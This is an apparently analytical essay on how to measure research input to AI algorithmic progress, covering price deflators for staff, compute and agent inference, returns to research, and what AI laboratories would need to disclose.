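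g_R = S_L × g_L + S_E × g_E + S_K × g_K

The assumption about doubling is harmless because R has no natural unit. If twice the research effort produces less than twice the progress, λ in the idea production function accounts for the difference.

The same result follows from spending. Spending on an input is its price times its quantity, so the growth of total spending is the share-weighted growth of prices plus the share-weighted growth of quantities. The second part is g_R, which gives:

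g_R = growth of spending − growth of input prices

A study can either count the inputs or divide the budget by an index of their prices. If the inputs' shares of the budget change between two years, the study can use each input's average share for the two years, as statistical agencies do for groups of workers.

### Why no existing deflator fits

Cunningham and colleagues say that no ready-made deflator suits AI research, because compute prices fall quickly and wages don't. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates American AI computing from data centres' electricity use and chip characteristics, then values it at rental prices. In 2024 and 2025, spending grew by about 144% a year and computing power by about 213%, which implies that the price of a unit of compute fell by 22% a year.

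Korinek and McKelvey hold the rental price of each type of chip constant, so all of this decline comes from newer chips that do more computing per dollar. They also mention that compute prices have been rising lately. A 28% increase in the rent on every chip over a year would cancel out the gain from newer chips. An index for AI research therefore needs current prices and can't just extend the past decline.

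To see what difference the deflator makes, take a laboratory that spends $100 million on researchers and $200 million on compute. A year later it has 2.5 times as many researchers, of the same ability, and 3.3 times as much compute. These rates are close to the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Suppose researchers' pay and the general graduate wage both rise by 3%, while the price of compute falls by 22%. Spending on each input then rises 2.57-fold, so the shares stay at one third and two thirds, and research input grows by:

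1/3 × log 2.5 + 2/3 × log 3.3 = 1.10

This is a 3.0-fold increase. Using the price index gives the same result, because input prices fall by 14% on average and 2.57 divided by 0.86 is 3.0.

Suppose instead that a bidding war triples researchers' pay and everything else is unchanged. The laboratory spends $750 million on staff and $515 million on compute in the second year, and staff's share of spending averages 46% over the two years.

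| Measure of growth | Researchers' pay rises 3% | Researchers' pay triples |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 2.5 times | 2.5 times |
| Total spending, no deflator | 2.6 times | 4.2 times |
| Total spending ÷ graduate wage | 2.5 times | 4.1 times |
| Total spending ÷ researchers' own pay | 2.5 times | 1.4 times |
| Total spending ÷ index of input prices | 3.0 times | 2.9 times |

The laboratory gains the same people and the same computers in both columns. Dividing its budget by the graduate wage overstates the growth in research input, because it counts higher pay as extra research. Dividing by researchers' own pay understates that growth, because it treats the price of compute as if it had tripled too. If algorithmic efficiency tripled over the same year, the return to research in the second column would be 0.8 with the graduate wage, 3.2 with researchers' own pay and 1.0 with the price index.

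Higher pay for the slower-growing input lowers the result slightly, as with the weights for grades of staff, but the result must still lie between 2.5 and 3.3. If the new researchers differed in ability from the old ones, the index would also need a constant-quality wage.

Bloom and colleagues divided research spending by a wage, deliberately leaving better equipment out of their measure. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating if outside inputs stopped growing. To answer that, they need to know how much compute past progress used, so their measure has to count cheaper compute as more input.

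### Keeping progress out of the input

Korinek and McKelvey also adjust their figures for better algorithms. The compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance falls by about two thirds a year, so they count each unit of training compute as producing three times as much as a year earlier. By this measure, American AI training grew almost ninefold a year.

That is a sensible way to measure the output of AI companies, but it would be a mistake to use it as the research input in Cunningham and colleagues' formula. If compute grew 8.8-fold a year instead of 3.3-fold, the return to research in the example would fall from 1.0 to 0.6, because algorithmic progress would count as both a result of research and an input to it.

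Better algorithms do make experiments cheaper, though. Whitfill accepted this in an online discussion of the estimates made with Wu, and agreed that the estimates understated how quickly compute was getting cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues' equation already has a separate elasticity for how existing efficiency affects new discoveries. If E is measured in physical units, the effect of cheaper experiments belongs in that elasticity. A model could include the effect in E instead, but would then have to remove it from the elasticity.

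### The return to research

Dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of research effort gives the return to research only if efficiency grows at a steady rate. Cunningham and colleagues derive this from:

change in log g_A = ε_R × g_R − (1 − ε_A) × g_A

Here g_A is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, and the left side is how fast that growth rate itself changes. ε_R and ε_A are the percentages by which the flow of new discoveries rises when research effort or existing efficiency rises by 1%. If g_A is constant, the left side is zero, and rearranging gives:

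g_A ÷ g_R = ε_R ÷ (1 − ε_A)

The right side is the return to research. With efficiency tripling every year, the example laboratory's return is log 3 ÷ 1.10, or about 1.0. Using headcount alone gives log 3 ÷ log 2.5, or 1.2. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, treat experimental compute as the only research input, partly because it simplifies their model. On that assumption, the laboratory's return is 0.9.

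Cunningham and colleagues cite several other estimates of algorithmic progress. Some cover only pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, while others cover the whole process of developing a model. The table applies the same growth in inputs to each:

| Progress measured | Annual gain in efficiency | Return: headcount only | Return: compute only | Return: both inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
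| Pretraining, small models | 1.5 times | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Pretraining, largest models | 2.5 times | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Pretraining, general estimate | 3 times | 1.20 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Whole process, 2025 estimate | 3.5 times | 1.37 | 1.05 | 1.14 |
| Whole process, 2026 estimate | 10 times | 2.51 | 1.93 | 2.09 |

Using the full index instead of headcount lowers the return by about 17% in every row, while the choice of efficiency estimate changes it almost sixfold. When staff and compute grow at similar rates, better data on algorithmic progress would therefore reduce uncertainty about the return more than a better measure of input would. The deflator matters as much as the efficiency estimate when a study starts from spending and pay has tripled.

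The index is also less sensitive than headcount to uncertainty about staff numbers. If staff triple each year instead of doubling, the return falls from 1.6 to 1.0 when based on headcount, but only from 1.07 to 0.95 when based on both inputs.

Sudden changes in research effort are a more serious problem. Suppose the true return is 1, and research effort and efficiency have both tripled every year. If effort then starts to grow sixfold a year, efficiency growth won't speed up immediately. The ratio of efficiency growth to effort growth falls to log 3 ÷ log 6, or about 0.6, although the true return is still 1. Estimates from the current boom could therefore be too low for a while, even with a perfect price index.

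### Cunningham and colleagues' calibration

For their own estimate, Cunningham and colleagues assume that staff and experimental compute both roughly triple each year. The cost shares then don't matter, because any weighted average of two equal growth rates equals that rate. With efficiency also tripling, the return to research is 1.

They combine this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which turns scores on many benchmarks into a single measure of AI capability. They estimate that tripling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about 7 points. A self-sustaining acceleration would then require each extra point to increase research effort by at least 15%.

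Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close AI companies are to the threshold using a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. The company's models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit, so a fourfold gain is 9% per point, below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated the gain. The gain also applies to the engineers' own tasks, which are only part of research effort.

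The threshold is inversely proportional to the return to research. With a return of 1.2, estimated from headcount alone, the threshold would be 13%, and Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining would stand. With efficiency growing tenfold a year, the return is 2.1 and the threshold about 7%, so a 9% gain would be enough for self-sustaining progress. The conclusion therefore depends on the choice of efficiency estimate, unless the true productivity gain is well below what the engineers reported. Cunningham and colleagues call the calibration very rough and expect the gain per point to rise.

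### Do spending shares show what each input contributes?

The index is based on the assumption that companies divide their money efficiently between staff and compute. When Whitfill and Wu posted their estimates online, a commenter objected that AI companies don't seem to do this. The commenter guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would increase its research output by 50%, while doubling its chips would increase it by only 18%. These guesses imply that the elasticity of output with respect to researchers is about 2.5 times that for compute. An efficient company would then spend about 2.5 times as much on researchers as on compute, but the commenter guessed that Anthropic spent only 0.28 times as much, about a ninth of the efficient ratio.

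Whitfill replied that the best available data came from a news report that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. The ratio of salaries to compute is then 0.7, which reduces the discrepancy to a factor of 3.5 if the guesses about research output also apply to OpenAI. Whitfill agreed that the cost equation might be wrong, for instance because fast hiring has costs beyond salaries or because large buyers of compute get discounts.

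Such hidden costs can explain why a company employs fewer researchers than their salaries alone would suggest. If managers can train only a limited number of newcomers, each hire uses some of their scarce time as well as a salary. Competition for staff can have the same effect. A laboratory that must raise everyone's pay to attract ten more people will stop hiring while an extra researcher is still worth much more than one salary. In both cases, researchers' share of spending understates their contribution.

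Other kinds of pay push the share in the opposite direction. When a company pays a researcher mainly to keep them away from a rival, part of the payment isn't for research. Compute budgets have similar problems. A company may buy chips for research because it expects to need them later for customers, or get them through a partnership at a non-market price.

Cunningham and colleagues answer that even if companies don't minimise costs, their spending still shows what they believe each input contributes. This is a weaker claim, because companies can be wrong and may spend for reasons other than research.

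Wrong weights cause only a small error as long as the inputs grow at similar rates. The commenter's guesses imply a weight of 71% on researchers instead of one third. In the example, research input would then grow 2.7-fold instead of 3.0-fold, and the return to research would be 1.1 instead of 1.0. The error can be much larger when one input grows far faster than the others, as AI labour now does.

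### AI agents as research labour

Headcount leaves out AI agents, models that carry out tasks such as writing code and running experiments with limited supervision. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August agents in the company's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, they had worked less in total than people did.

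Suppose the organisation's headcount stays at 1,000. If an hour of an agent's work is worth an hour of a person's, total research labour rises in a few months from the equivalent of fewer than 2,000 people to 4,100. If an agent's hour is worth only a tenth as much, it rises from fewer than 1,100 to 1,310. The second estimate may be closer to the truth, though the evidence is thin. OpenAI found that among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning.

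Spending figures include this work under compute. The median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth each used more than $7,000. The average must therefore be at least $940 a day, or about $235,000 over 250 working days. Dividing this by a graduate wage of $120,000 would add about two effective researchers for each human one, while counting only payroll would add none.

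Using the customer price is also debatable. Running the models probably costs OpenAI less than it charges. But if the company is short of chips and could have sold the same capacity, the customer price is closer to what it gives up by using the models itself.

Cunningham and colleagues' index accounts for AI labour by giving inference its own weight and growth rate, but they have almost no data on either. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), a product announcement, reports that the share of the company's research compute used for internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. Over the same period, internal use of agents grew about 22-fold when measured in tokens, the fragments of text that models process. Measured growth therefore depends heavily on the unit, although the two figures may not cover the same teams.

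An input that grows from almost nothing is hard to put into any index. Suppose inference rises from 0.1% to 10% of research compute in six months. Staff and total research compute keep growing at the annual rates in the earlier example, and staff still account for a third of spending. Over the six months, research input grows 1.6-fold if we weight the inputs by their initial cost shares, 2.2-fold if we use the final shares and 1.9-fold if we use the average of the two. If we treated all compute as one input, research input would grow 1.7-fold. Updating the shares every month would help, but companies don't publish them.

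Cunningham and colleagues leave the surge out of their calibration. They reason that inference still takes a small share of spending, and that the efficiency estimate they use dates from 2024, before coding agents became common. These are fair reasons in a study of past progress, but they would not justify leaving inference out of a study that covers 2026.

### When the AI itself improves

The same amount of inference also does more research when the model is better. Cunningham and colleagues model the effective number of AI researchers as:

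N = K × C^γ

C is the model's capability and γ is how much capability adds to each unit of compute. The cited evidence puts γ between 0.15 and 0.3, if capability is the exponential of the Epoch score. Each extra point on that score then makes a unit of inference compute worth 16% to 35% more researchers. The 16 points that Anthropic's models gained would multiply the number of researchers a unit is worth by between 11 and 120.

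This improvement should be part of research input, but a price index based on the rent of chips would miss it. To include it, we would add γ times the growth of capability to the growth of inference compute:

g_R = S_L × g_L + S_E × g_E + S_K × (g_K + γ × g_C)

The equivalent deflator for AI labour is the price of an effective AI researcher, which falls whenever models improve. Measuring it is like measuring a constant-quality wage for people, except that the quality can change manyfold within a year. It is also harder to avoid counting progress twice, because AI capability depends on algorithmic efficiency, which is the output the study is meant to explain.

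The formula also connects cost shares to the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. Under the same model, one extra point of capability raises research effort by γ × S_K. If γ is 0.3, inference would have to take about half of all research spending to reach the 15% threshold, and if γ is 0.15, spending the entire budget on inference would fall slightly short.

Returns to extra spending on agents may also diminish quickly. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which an agent tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Human contributors needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1% of improvement. The agent's first improvements cost less, but its progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars. Dollars spent on agents and on people are therefore not interchangeable, though this result comes from a single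 run on one task. If companies spend well past the point where agents stop being useful, a spending-based index will overstate AI's contribution.

### Capital's share of spending

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose using the division of the budget itself to track how much research AI has taken over. Their metric, the capital share, is:

capital share = compute costs for research and development ÷ total research and development spending × 100

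They expect this percentage to rise as AI takes on tasks that people used to do. They consider it easy to calculate because companies already track research spending for budgets and taxes. But they warn that it can also rise for other reasons, such as larger training runs, changes in the price of compute, or waste.

Their list omits higher pay, which can push the capital share the wrong way. In the example with tripled pay, compute grows faster than staff, but its share of spending falls from 67% to 41%. A regulator watching only the capital share would conclude that research had become less automated. Cheaper compute can move the capital share in either direction. The share rises if companies respond by using much more compute, as Whitfill and Wu's main estimate implies, but falls if they need people and compute in fixed proportions.

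Chan and colleagues suggest combining the capital share with data on how companies use their compute, which would help separate spending on AI labour from spending on training. On its own, the capital share can't distinguish a laboratory that has replaced researchers with agents from one that has started a larger training run. Chan and colleagues also suggest comparing a company's internal inference with its inference for customers, since growth alone raises both.

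They also propose publishing researcher headcount, excluding people who build products or work in business roles, which would fix the main flaw in company-wide staff figures. However, they note that headcount may stay high or even rise as research is automated, because people are more valuable while some essential tasks still need them.

They would also track differences in researchers' performance, and list salaries as one possible measure. A widening gap might show that AI tools have made some researchers far more productive than others. But bidding wars such as the one Meta started in 2025 make salaries a poor guide to productivity.

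### What laboratories would have to publish

Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies for the data that their index lacks. The most useful data would be total yearly research spending and a deflator that each company builds from its own prices. They also ask for spending on experimental compute and on inference for research. They want staff numbers broken down by seniority and by whether staff are researchers or engineers, which an index would need to weight staff by grade. To measure output, they ask for the compute used to train models since 2024, because estimates of algorithmic progress after that date are weak.

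Even complete accounts would not show whether each input's share of costs matches its contribution to research progress. One proposed test is to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute and compare their progress. Because this would be expensive, the proposed alternatives are a cheaper version that uses AI labour in place of human labour and, cheapest of all, a survey of research managers.

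Companies have reasons to keep much of this private. Chan and colleagues rate the breakdown of compute as highly sensitive, because it would show competitors how much compute a company has and how productively the company uses it. They rate the capital share as only moderately sensitive. They recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry totals, and that independent organisations estimate headcount and compute use from public sources.

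The price index needs less disclosure than this, because it uses only growth rates and shares. A company could report that its research spending grew 4.2-fold and its input prices 1.46-fold without revealing any salaries or the size of its computing clusters. Outsiders could then calculate that its research input grew 2.9-fold, but they would still have to trust the price index. A company could understate the growth of its research input by treating improvements in staff or models as higher prices. Chan and colleagues similarly worry that companies might understate automation to avoid government intervention, and suggest that independent organisations check the figures. An auditor could verify the index against pay for the same grades of staff and the company's compute contracts without making either public.
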